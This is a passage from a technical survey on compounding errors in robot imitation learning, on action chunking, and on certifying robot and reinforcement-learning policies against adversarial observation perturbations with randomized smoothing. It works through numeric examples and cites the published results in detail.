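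The result holds however the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so it covers both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from recorded data. Adding noise to the actions doesn't help if the noise has the same distribution in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a worse factor, 2^T, for physics that is unstable without the expert, provided the state space has enough dimensions. This factor applies to any algorithm and any kind of policy it returns.

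### Discrete and continuous actions

Older theory gave more optimistic bounds because it dealt with finite sets of actions. Suppose a cloned policy with three possible moves has a 0.0001 probability of choosing a different move from the expert at each step. By the union bound, at most 1% of 100-step runs contain a mistake, and the others match the expert's run exactly. Even if every mistake ruins the rest of the run, the expected loss grows only polynomially with the horizon.

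A policy that outputs a speed almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds 1, from n sample points. An algorithm can learn the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its probability of being exactly right at a new point is zero. In a proof based on counting mistakes, every step would then count as a mistake.

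Some vision-language-action models, large networks that map camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions, round the actions to a grid, which makes the list of possible actions finite again. But the rounding error can compound. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that its effect grows only polynomially if the expert's runs are stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that it is unlikely to choose noticeably different actions in two nearby states. Ordinary Lipschitz continuity isn't enough, and they give a case in which a Lipschitz policy imitates a Lipschitz expert with exponentially growing error.

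### Ways around the lower bound

The exponential bound for stable physics covers smooth policies that react only to the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues drop these restrictions in a one-dimensional example, where taking action a in state x leads to either ρx + a or −ρx + a, with a known ρ > 1 and an unknown sign. A policy that alternates between a = ρx and a = −ρx reaches zero within two steps, because one of the two actions always cancels the error. Choosing between them at random also works fairly well, because each step removes the error with probability one half, although the error otherwise grows by a factor of 2ρ. A deterministic policy that ignores the time can also work if it switches between the two actions in bands that get narrower closer to zero, but such a policy is far from smooth.

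Nobody would use these stylised policies on a robot, but they suggest why diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, might perform better than a plain network, because a diffusion policy's randomness can depend on the state.

More varied demonstrations can also limit how fast errors grow. If the expert's states are spread out enough, instead of all lying on the line x = 0, the recordings show how the expert corrects errors. The execution error of ordinary behaviour cloning then grows only polynomially with the horizon, even if the physics is unstable without the expert.

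Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a four-dimensional version of system 1, with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. The error of a plain cloned network compounded strongly. A diffusion policy did better, and it did better still, with no exponential error growth, when it executed its actions in blocks of 4 or 8 without observing the state in between. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy. As the plain network trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in execution rose. The system was built to be difficult, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often real tasks behave this way.

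### Action chunks

Most current robot policies predict several consecutive actions at once, called an action chunk, which the robot executes before querying the policy again. The policy cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, so it cannot amplify them.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks make the closed loop stable if the physics is stable in open loop. They picture the policy as planning each chunk with an internal model of the physics. This model may be wrong, but the policy must be stable within it. Suppose both the real physics and the planned runs satisfy the definition with constants C and ρ, and the action changes by at most L_π times the change in state. If two runs differ by e at the start of a chunk, their kth planned actions differ by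 at most L_π C ρ^{k−1} e. Putting this into the definition of stability shows that after ℓ steps the runs differ by at most

(C ρ^ℓ + C² L_π ℓ ρ^{ℓ−1}) · e.

With C = 1.5, ρ = 0.7 and L_π = 1, the factor is 3.3 for single steps but 0.95 for chunks of ten, so errors shrink from one chunk to the next. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with C and L_π, and the error bound doesn't depend on the horizon. This guarantee requires the robot to execute the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a robot that predicts ten actions and uses only the first.

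If the physics is unstable, errors grow uncorrected during each chunk. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For such systems, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues instead disturb the expert's movements in some of the demonstrations and record the corrections, so that the error grows by at most a factor proportional to the horizon.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) doubt that uninterrupted execution is the main benefit of chunking. They assume only that changes in the state and action change the next state by at most their sum, and that a change in the state changes the action by at most the same amount. An error e can then double at every step, growing by a factor of 2^T over T steps. In a chunk of k steps, all the actions depend on the first state, so each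 adds at most e. The error therefore grows by at most a factor of k + 1 per chunk, or (k + 1)^{T/k} over the whole run. For T = 100 and k = 10, the bound falls from about 10^30 to 2.6 × 10^10, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. The same bound applies to a delayed policy, which computes a new action at every step, but from an observation k steps old.

They compared the three approaches on simulated manipulation tasks, with these success rates:

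| Tasks | Single steps | Chunks | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Delay accounts for nearly all of the gain on the Libero tasks, but not on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from observations made at different times. They also found that human demonstrators pause, for example before pulling a drawer, and a policy that uses only the current state has no information about how long the pause has lasted. *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) reports results consistent with this. With a single camera frame as input, its policy's performance collapsed when the chunk was cut from 32 actions to 8, but with a history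 of 32 steps the 8-action chunk performed best. So good results with chunks are not evidence that a robot's physics is stable.

Very long chunks reduce performance even when moderate ones help. In *When to Switch* (2026), a vision-language-action model with an improved method for joining chunks completed 34.4% of its test tasks with 10-step chunks, 33.0% with 20 and 28.5% with 30. With 40-step chunks, it did slightly worse than the unimproved model did with 5-step chunks (24.6%), probably because the robot drifts too far between queries.

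### Measured error growth

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. From each of thousands of states, Goyal changed one action by about a trained policy's typical error and tracked the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs for 24 steps. Goyal classed a state as stable if the difference, measured by a fitted trend, at least halved over those steps, and as unstable if it at least doubled.

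When the robot replayed its remaining commands, at most 5.5% of the states in any task were stable, and 3% to 31% were unstable. The rest showed no clear trend. Over the first 8 steps alone, 40% to 85% of states were unstable. Differences typically grew fast and then levelled off without shrinking.

When the policy chose a new action at every step, the clear growth often disappeared, but the differences rarely shrank. In this setting, only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, while hundreds were not. Goyal injected one error per run, so the measurements don't show whether repeated errors add up. But they are evidence against any guarantee for these tasks that assumes a single contraction rate for all states.

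A certificate can use a separate factor L_t for each step instead of the worst factor for every step. Suppose the arm shrinks differences by a factor of 0.9 during 90 steps of free movement and stretches them by 1.2 during 10 steps of contact. An initial difference is then multiplied by 1.2^10 × 0.9^90, which leaves it at less than a thousandth of its original size. Using the worst factor for all 100 steps would give a bound of 1.2^100, or about 80 million times the original size.

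### Learning a policy and verifying one

The theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues limits what an algorithm can learn from demonstrations when the physics is unknown. An engineer who knows the physics can still prove guarantees about a finished policy. In system 1, for example, anyone who knows the equations can see that k = −1.25 removes an error in x at once, and can certify that policy for any horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the physics could also avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system, though the search might take a very long time.

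The policy with k = −1.25 is stable in system 1, but in system 2 it more than doubles any error in x at every step. Recordings of the experts' runs fit both systems perfectly. The recordings used to check the world model f therefore have to include disturbed runs. If they cover only normal operation, a correct proof about f may not apply to the real arm under attack.

If f is trustworthy, the remaining unknown in the recursion is c, the error an attack can add in one step. The size of c depends on how far a perturbed image can move the policy's action.

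## What can be certified when the output is a continuous action?

An attack almost always changes a steering angle or joint command at least slightly, so a certificate for a continuous action has to bound how much the action can change, and someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues leave that decision to the user in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*. In their example, a system estimates a camera's position in a scene 100 m across, and the user might accept errors of up to 0.5 m.

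If each step of the closed loop multiplies the cup's existing deviation by at most L = 0.95 and adds at most c, the total deviation never exceeds 20c. The cup is therefore guaranteed to stay within 1 cm of its undisturbed path if c is at most 0.5 mm. With a forearm half a metre long, 0.5 mm at the cup corresponds to an error of 0.001 rad in the elbow command.

### Averaging the commands

Randomized smoothing can be applied to continuous outputs if the policy computes a command for each of many noisy copies of the image and the robot executes the mean command instead of taking a vote. Suppose every command lies in a range of width w, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the attack adds a perturbation of length ε to the image.

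The mean weights each noisy image by a Gaussian density centred on the image that the robot received. The attack moves the centre by ε, which raises the density in some places and lowers it in others. In the worst case, the policy outputs its highest command wherever the density rises and its lowest wherever it falls. The mean then changes by w times the probability that the attack moves from one region to the other, which is

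2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

This is the area under the standard normal curve between −ε/2σ and ε/2σ. The curve is nowhere higher than 1/√(2π), and the strip is ε/σ wide, so

change in the mean command ≤ wε / (σ√(2π)).

With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound for an elbow with a range of w = 2 rad is 0.1/0.251, or about 0.4 rad. An error that large could move the cup by 20 cm, which is 400 times the tolerance. Yet an attack of this size, spread equally over 100,000 pixel values, changes each one by only 0.04 of a brightness level out of 255.

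*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a sharper version that accounts for where the mean lies in its range, but the resulting bounds are still too loose to be much use for controlling the arm. A mean in the middle of the range can move by up to 0.38 rad either way. If it lies nine tenths of the way up, it can fall by up to 0.23 rad or rise by up to 0.13 rad.

The bound is loose because it uses only the mean and the range. A policy whose noisy commands all agree to within 0.01 rad gets the same bound as one with the same mean whose commands jump between the two limits. More noise would lower the bound, but reaching 0.001 rad would require σ = 40, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The robot also has to estimate the mean, and with 100 noisy copies the standard error can be as large as 0.1 rad.

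### The median and the trimmed mean

Chiang and colleagues propose executing the median of the noisy commands instead. Whether a command is at most y is a yes-or-no question, so the smoothing proof for classifiers applies at every threshold y. If a share p of the noisy commands is at most y without an attack, the share under attack lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). With ε/σ = 0.5, the median under attack lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy commands without an attack.

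Suppose the noisy elbow commands follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 rad. The two percentiles are then 0.025 rad on either side of the median, a bound 16 times tighter than the one for the mean. The bound for the median also stays finite when the output range is unlimited, whereas the bound for the mean becomes infinite. An error of 0.025 rad is still 25 times what the cup allows, but an engineer can now tighten the bound by training the policy to give steadier commands under noise. A standard deviation of 0.002 rad would be enough.

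*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) applies the median to robot-style control. It smooths policies that learn by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in both training and testing. It uses the median because outliers hardly affect it, so a small number of samples gives a better estimate.

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues analyse the trimmed mean, which is intermediate between the mean and the median. The robot sorts n noisy commands, discards the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest. If at most k of the n commands fall outside the tolerated interval, all the remaining commands lie inside it, and so does their average. The probability that the average lies inside the interval is therefore at least the binomial probability that k or fewer commands fall outside it.

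If 90% of noisy commands are tolerable and n = 50, discarding 10 from each end gives a tolerable average with probability 0.99. Without trimming, all 50 commands would have to be tolerable, which has probability 0.005. An attack with ε/σ = 0.5 can reduce the tolerable share from 90% to 78%. The guaranteed probability of a tolerable average then falls below one half if 10 commands are discarded from each end, but stays above 0.99 if 20 are. Heavier trimming protects against stronger attacks but brings the result closer to the plain median.

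### Pass left or pass right

If the box is directly in the arm's way, the arm needs a command of −0.5 rad to pass it on the left or +0.5 rad to pass it on the right. When half of the noisy commands are "left" and half are "right", their mean is 0, and the arm drives the cup into the box. The mean is robust because a small attack changes it only slightly, but the policy itself would never give that command.

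For a single joint, the median picks one of the two commands. When several joints move together, the robot takes the median of each joint separately, and the combination may be one that the policy never produced. The certified interval can also be too wide when the noisy commands are closely split. At ε/σ = 0.5, the interval extends to the 69th percentile. If 60% of the commands are "left", the median is −0.5 rad but the 69th percentile is +0.5 rad, so the interval stretches from one side of the box to the other and includes the collision in the middle. More than 69% of the commands must agree for the interval to stay on one side.

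In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) keep alternative outputs separate by grouping the noisy outputs into clusters. Their method computes a trimmed mean within each cluster and picks one of these means at random, with probability proportional to its cluster's size. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the result lies in one of several small boxes, one per cluster, for any attack within the radius. On a simulated quadrotor with several possible routes around obstacles, the method reduced collisions by 90% compared with earlier smoothing.

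The theorem covers one output at a time, so it does not guarantee the measured reduction in collisions. A robot that queries the policy ten times a second could draw "left" at one step and "right" at the next, even though every draw is inside a certified box. Executing a long action chunk or keeping to the first choice would avoid this, but the certificate would then also have to cover that rule.

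### Certified forecasts

Self-driving cars predict where nearby pedestrians and vehicles will go. Researchers call this trajectory prediction, where "trajectory" means another road user's future path, not a run of the robot. The forecasts are continuous and often include several plausible paths, so they are a realistic test for these bounds.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, smoothed three networks that predict a pedestrian's next 12 positions from the last 9. They made 100 noisy copies of the past positions, passed each through a filter that removes part of the noise, and took the median forecast. They also tried the mean, which required clamping the outputs to the range seen in training because positions have no natural limits. The resulting bounds were still considerably wider than with the median. The threat model allows a perturbation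 with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.1 m over all nine positions, or about 3 cm per position if the attacker spreads it evenly.

| Network | Error of the final position, original | Smoothed | Certified worst case | Forecasts that collide with a neighbour, smoothed | Certified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
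| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, and the computation took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card. The noise filter made the bounds much tighter. For EqMotion at an error of 1.2 m, it reduced the certified deviation of the final position from 1.20 m to 0.78 m. But the bounds are still coarse. The last column shows that in about half of the scenes, a neighbour's real path runs through the region where the forecast might lie, so the certificate can't rule out a collision there. The algorithm in Bahari and colleagues' paper also takes the percentiles directly from the 100 samples, without the margin for sampling error that Chiang and colleagues add.

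*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the forecast to a yes-or-no question by checking whether it is within a distance s of the path the pedestrian took. If the answer is yes for a share p of the noisy inputs, it remains yes for a majority of noisy inputs under any perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). Miri Rekavandi and colleagues had already pointed out that a tolerance turns a continuous output into two classes in this way.

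Modern predictors return many forecasts for the same input, and TrajRS offers one certificate for the best forecast and another for all of them. In practice, the second certificate guarantees, with statistical confidence, that at least 99% of the forecasts are close enough. For the best of 20 forecasts, smoothing hardly changed the average error of two networks and improved one of them, from 0.27 m to about 0.21 m. The error of a third network, MemoNet, rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m at the highest noise level.

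The certificate for all forecasts is harder to obtain. In one scene, with a tolerance of s = 2 m, two networks reached a certified radius of 0.73 m, nearly the most that 1,000 samples allow at that noise level. MemoNet got no certificate at s = 2 m, but reached a radius of 0.17 m at s = 3 m and 0.56 m at s = 5 m. These tolerances are large, since 2 m can separate a pedestrian on the kerb from one in the road.

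TrajRS compares the forecast with what the pedestrian did next, which a moving car can't know yet. The certificate can therefore evaluate a predictor on recorded data but can't serve as a warning during a drive. Bahari and colleagues' bound for a single forecast doesn't require the pedestrian's true path, because it measures the distance from the smoothed forecast, but their version for several forecasts needs the true path to select the closest one.

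Even a tight certified forecast would not certify the car, because the car's planner turns the forecast into a steering and braking command, and a planner that compares alternatives may switch from "go" to "wait" over a difference of a few centimetres. A proof about the car has to include the planner, or the planner has to choose a manoeuvre that is safe for every forecast in the certified region. The people in the datasets were also not reacting to this car. On a real street, the pedestrian responds to the car's braking and the next forecast starts from that response, so the closed loop includes a person whose behaviour nobody has modelled exactly.

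Smoothing may reduce errors under attack even without a certificate. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged 20 noisy forecasts for vehicles at German roundabouts but reported no certified bounds for them. An attack that moved the past path by at most 0.25 m raised one network's average error from 0.12 m to 4.99 m. Adding noise to the positions reduced the error under attack to 1.41 m but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 m. Adding strong noise to the vehicle's controls instead raised the error under attack to 10.6 m, about twice the error with no defence.

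### Rounding actions to commands

An engineer can turn the problem back into classification by limiting the robot to a fixed list of commands. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that generate text. A second program, called an oracle, assigns each generated answer to a command such as "base-forward", "gripper-close" or "base-turn-left-slow". The robot then takes a vote over the commands produced from noisy images, and the usual certified radius applies.

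An oracle can misread the model's answer. For two possible answers, Seferis and colleagues assume that it mistakes each for the other with the same probability e. If the oracle reports the majority answer for a share q of the samples, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For q = 0.90 and e = 0.05 that is 0.94, so ignoring the errors only makes the certificate more cautious. This relies on the errors being symmetric. Suppose the model answers "left" 40% of the time and "right" 60% of the time, and the oracle misreads 30% of the "right" answers but none of the "left" answers. It then reports "left" for 58% of the samples, which makes the wrong answer the majority. If the robot executes whatever command the oracle returns, the certificate can instead cover the model and the oracle as one system. It then applies to the robot's command, even if that command misrepresents the model's text.

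Restricting the robot to a fixed set of commands helps a trajectory proof greatly, because frame certificates can then be enough for a whole recorded run, as they were for the arm with three moves. But it also makes the robot's movements less precise. "Turn left slowly" is one preset speed, and handling a cup may require something in between. With a finer grid of 256 levels for each of seven joints, there are about 7 × 10^16 possible commands, and the noisy votes may spread over so many of them that none gets a majority. Voting on each joint separately avoids this but still fails whenever a command lies near the edge between two levels, even if moving to the next level would be harmless.

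Speed is another obstacle. On four data-centre graphics cards, Seferis and colleagues needed 2.8 seconds for 100 samples and 38 seconds for 1,000. The certified radius with 100 samples was about half that with 10,000. These results come from a chat model under image attacks meant to make it answer harmful requests, not from a robot.

### Filters that discard actions

Many controllers check a proposed action and discard it if it would cause a collision. If the robot also uses smoothing, it may vote only among the noisy samples that pass the check. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves that the usual radius can then be wrong. In the paper's setting, smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the proposed action instead of the image. A fixed filter removes some of the resulting samples, and each remaining sample has a label from a finite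 list, such as "pass left" or "pass right".

Suppose the filter discards nine samples out of ten, and 90% of the survivors pass on the left. Then 9% of all samples both survive and pass on the left. The smoothing proof limits how fast this 9% can change when an attack moves the centre of the cloud. It does not directly limit the 90% share of surviving votes, which is the 9% divided by the survival rate, because the survival rate also changes with the centre.

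Their one-dimensional counterexample concerns a classifier that ignores uncertain votes, but the same numbers apply to a sideways command u. In that case, the noise has σ = 1, a box blocks every command between −1 and 1, and the proposed command is −0.1.

| Centre of the cloud | Survive and pass left | Discarded | Survive and pass right | "Left" among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 18.4% | 68.0% | 13.6% | 57.6% |
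| 0.01 | 15.6% | 68.3% | 16.1% | 49.2% |

Putting 57.6% into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the situation is symmetric around zero, so the decision changes as soon as the centre passes zero, which is 0.1 away. A shift of 0.11 is well inside the calculated radius, yet it makes the robot pass on the right.

The gap can be much larger. If the filter discards everything between −5 and 5, a proposal about 0.21 from zero gives one side 90% of the surviving votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 1.28, six times the true distance. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any surviving majority below 100%, some filter puts the boundary arbitrarily close to the proposal. The surviving votes alone therefore can't justify any positive radius.

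The usual formula remains valid for the votes that survive the filter if the set of permitted actions is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted actions contains only permitted actions. Limits on each joint's speed define a convex set, so a filter that enforces only those limits keeps the formula valid. An obstacle usually makes the set non-convex, because the line from "pass left" to "pass right" runs through the obstacle. Khilji and colleagues show with an L-shaped counterexample that a permitted set in one piece isn't enough. An engineer can avoid the problem by using a fixed rule to move each forbidden sample to a permitted action instead of discarding it. Every sample then still counts, and the usual proof applies.

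If the filter has to stay, the repair is to count the discarded samples. Let s_A be the probability that a sample survives and has the winning label, and s_B the same for the runner-up. The decision can't change within

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

In the one-dimensional example this gives ½ · (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, exactly the distance to the boundary. The robot's behaviour stays the same, and the calculation needs no further samples. Figueiredo and colleagues face a similar division when they average within a cluster, and they handle it by separately bounding the probability of the cluster and that of the box inside it.

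Khilji and colleagues compared the two radii at 448 states of a simulated task in which a robot must reach a target and avoid obstacles. They calculated the probabilities from Gaussian formulas, without a trained policy. The uncorrected radius extended past a decision boundary at all 448 states, while the corrected radius never did. The median radius was 0.33 without the correction and 0.23 with it.

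Khilji and colleagues' tests with trained networks use image classifiers. One published defence discards noisy images on which the network is less than 90% confident. At a radius of 0.5, the uncorrected formula certifies 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the corrected one certifies 32%. Smoothing without the filter certifies 39%, so the filter weakened the valid guarantee in this case. In a search over 128 images from a similar dataset, they confirmed 12 whose label changed inside the uncorrected radius.

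For a robot with continuous commands, the corrected radius guarantees which label is chosen, for example that the arm still passes on the left, but it doesn't bound how much the command can change within that label.

### Filtered actions over a whole run

Khilji and colleagues' result for a finite horizon allows continuous actions. At each step, the controller proposes an action and the attacker shifts it. The robot then draws one or more noisy samples around the shifted proposal and executes the first that passes the check. If none passes, it tries a fixed list of fallback actions, and if those fail too, it stops. The attacker may choose each shift after seeing the run so far, but before the robot draws that step's noise.

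With one sample per step and the same σ throughout, suppose that the squared lengths of the shifts never add up to more than B². Any outcome that has probability p without an attack then has a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

with one. The outcome can be anything that the record of the run shows, such as "no collision in 500 steps". No division by a survival rate occurs, because the filter is a fixed part of the process that turns noise into a run, and p already includes its effect. If the robot draws several independent samples around the same proposal, the attacker shifts them all at once. Four such samples double the effective budget B.

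Khilji and colleagues tested this in simulation with three trained controllers that steer a point-shaped robot past hazards to a goal. They ran each controller from 256 starting positions with σ = 0.2, and certified the probability that the robot touches no hazard before it reaches the goal or 500 steps pass. The best controller succeeded in 211 of the 256 runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.69 on its probability of success without an attack. For B = 0.02, the guaranteed probability was 0.66 for this controller and 0.56 for the weakest one.

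Most successes were runs that ran out of time, since at most 107 of the 256 runs in any setting reached the goal without touching a hazard. The budget B = 0.02 is also small. Spread evenly over 500 steps, it allows a shift of 0.0009 per step, less than 1/200 of the noise. The largest budget at which any controller kept a guarantee of one half was about 0.1, which allows a shift of 0.0044 per step.

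The guarantee covers shifts of the proposed action. To apply it to an attack on the camera, an engineer also needs a proved limit on how far a changed image can shift that action. The bound for the median could supply this limit. If the limit were 0.025 at every step, as in the elbow example, the attacker could use a total of 0.025 × √500 = 0.56 over 500 steps, more than five times the largest budget in the test.

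## Can the result of a whole episode be certified directly?

Kumar and colleagues certify the outcome of an episode (one complete run) rather than its individual actions. Their method, policy smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. The robot acts on that single noisy observation instead of taking a vote over several, so the method adds almost no computing time.

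To obtain a certificate, an engineer runs the arm many times with the noise but without an attack, and estimates the probability p that a run succeeds. "Success" can be any yes-or-no property of the complete run, such as "the cup arrived and never touched the box". If the attacker's perturbations over the whole run have a combined length of at most B, the probability of success under attack is at least

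Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For p = 0.95 and B = σ, the bound is 0.74. It has the same form as the bound for filtered actions in the previous section, and both hold against adaptive attackers who commit to each perturbation before the robot draws that step's noise.

In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is flying away from the paddle usually does no harm. A proof built from frame certificates ends at that move anyway, but under policy smoothing the episode still counts as a success if the agent wins the point.

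### The proof for an adaptive attacker

The proof compares how likely each possible run is with and without the attack. Let η_t be the total offset added to the image at step t, which is the noise plus the attacker's perturbation δ_t. The attacker can affect the run only through these offsets. Given the same offsets so far, the table, the arm and the policy behave in the same way whether or not there is an attack, so everything that describes them cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Only the Gaussian terms remain:

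(likelihood with attack) / (likelihood without) = Π_t exp((2 η_t·δ_t − ‖δ_t‖²) / 2σ²).

The proof therefore needs no model of the physics and no access to the network's weights.

An attacker may also make random choices, but one that always acts on the outcome of those choices that is worst for the robot does at least as much damage. So it is enough to consider deterministic attackers, whose perturbation at each step is a fixed function of the run so far.

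The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, then identifies the worst case. Among all definitions of success that hold with probability p without an attack, the attack lowers that probability most for the one that counts the runs with the lowest ratio as successes. When the attacker adapts, this set of runs can have a complicated shape. Kumar and colleagues simplify it by working backwards from the end of the run, a step they call the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so once the earlier part of the run is fixed, the worst case depends only on the combined length of the remaining perturbations. If the last two have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, a single perturbation of length 0.5 at the earlier of the two steps has the same worst case, because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². Repeating this moves the whole budget into the first image, where it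 shifts one pixel value by B. Comparing the two resulting bell curves, which are a distance B apart, gives the formula.

The two-reading example that broke the ordinary smoothing proof can also be used to test this theorem. In that example, σ was 1, the budget was 0.5 and the run succeeded half the time without an attack, so the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Reacting to the first reading helped the attacker, who made the run fail 69% of the time, but this lowered the success rate exactly to the guaranteed minimum and not below it.

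The bound is tight, meaning that no higher guarantee can follow from p, B and σ alone. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a one-step game in which the agent earns the reward if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold. A particular robot may do much better than this worst case. In their tests, the smoothed agents lost much less reward under attack than in the certified worst case. They could not tell whether the certificates were loose for those games or the attack was weak. The attack could have been weak because an attacker can predict only the agent's average reaction, while the agent acts on one random draw.

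### From success to total reward

When the outcome is a score, the same theorem applies separately to the probability of reaching each threshold. Suppose the arm earns 50 points for lifting the cup and 50 more for delivering it. In noisy runs without an attack, it scores at least 50 points with probability 0.98 and 100 points with probability 0.90, so its mean score is 94. With B/σ = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that an attack cannot push these probabilities below 0.94 and 0.78, so the mean score is at least 86. Kumar and colleagues estimated such probabilities from 10,000 episodes per certificate and allowed for sampling error at 95% confidence.

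The experiments covered four tasks. In cart-pole, the agent receives four numbers and balances a pole for up to 200 steps. Two other tasks were shortened video games in which the agent receives 84 × 84 greyscale images. Pong lasted for a single point, or about 100 steps, and Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, lasted for 250 steps. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has up to 999 steps to climb a hill. In cart-pole and Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under attack.

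The agents also used earlier frames, and the threat model lets the attacker alter each frame only once, when it arrives. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can rewrite the agent's memory. Kumar and colleagues made the Atari games random by sometimes repeating the agent's last action. Otherwise, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it fully robust to changes in the frames but useless elsewhere.

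### The cost of a long horizon

The formula doesn't contain the number of steps, T, because B limits the total over the whole run. But an attacker limited to ε per step can reach a total of ε√T, so the guarantee against that attacker weakens as T grows. With ε = 0.05, σ = 0.2 and p = 0.95, it shrinks as follows.

| Steps | B | B/σ | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
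| 16 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 43 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.0004 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.74 for 400 steps, σ would have to rise from 0.2 to 1.0, and the policy would still have to succeed in 95% of its runs. Noise of that size hides almost everything in an image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

Some tasks are this fragile. Suppose a robot estimates its position by adding up its speed readings, and the run succeeds if the sum stays below a limit. After T steps, the attacker has shifted the sum by 0.05T, while the noise in the sum has grown to 0.2√T. Their ratio is 0.05√T/0.2, the same as in the table, so no better guarantee is possible for this robot.

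Early perturbations fade in a stable closed loop, but the theorem gives the same guarantee as it would without that stability, because the proof uses nothing about the physics except the measured p. The advantage of relying only on p is that nobody has to model the table.

Kumar and colleagues had this problem with the full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 points. Each point depends only slightly on the one before, so a perturbation can't do lasting damage. But the proof must also hold for an environment in which every perturbation affects all later rewards, and the certificate for the full game guaranteed a lower score than undefended agents actually got under attack.

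### Percentiles and search trees

CROP, by Wu and colleagues, includes two ways to certify the reward of a run. Its global version resembles policy smoothing, but it starts from a limit ε on each step and offers two bounds. The first uses the greatest rate at which the mean reward can change. For a task with reward 0 or 1, this allows the mean to fall by up to 0.80 · ε√T/σ. When ε√T = σ, a success rate of 0.95 could fall to 0.15 under this bound, while the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that it can't fall below 0.74. Wu and colleagues call the first bound too loose for practical use.

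The second bound concerns percentiles. When ε√T = σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of rewards in noisy runs without an attack. Wu and colleagues' proof doesn't cover adaptive attackers, but the percentile bound still holds against them. This is because "the reward is at most y" is a yes-or-no outcome, and the theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula for it.

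The number of sampled runs limits the size of attack that can be certified. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the median bound works only up to ε√T = 3.43σ, because beyond that it relies on a percentile too low to estimate from the sample. Over the 500 steps that Wu and colleagues used for Atari games, the attacker's limit per step must therefore stay below 0.15σ. Policy smoothing has the same maximum, so even if all 10,000 runs succeed, the engineer can't guarantee a success rate of one half for any B above 3.43σ.

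CROP's local version, the tree search described earlier, smooths each decision separately, so its formula has no √T. For one robustly trained Freeway policy with σ = 0.75, it guaranteed at least two points in 200 steps when every image could be perturbed by a length of up to 1.2. Over the whole episode, such an attack can reach a total length of 17, or almost 23σ, and policy smoothing guarantees practically nothing at that length.

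The search also takes longer as the horizon grows, and some searches took four to five days. Rewards arrive at almost every step in cart-pole and in Highway, a driving simulation with five possible commands, and Wu and colleagues cut the horizon to 10 steps in both.

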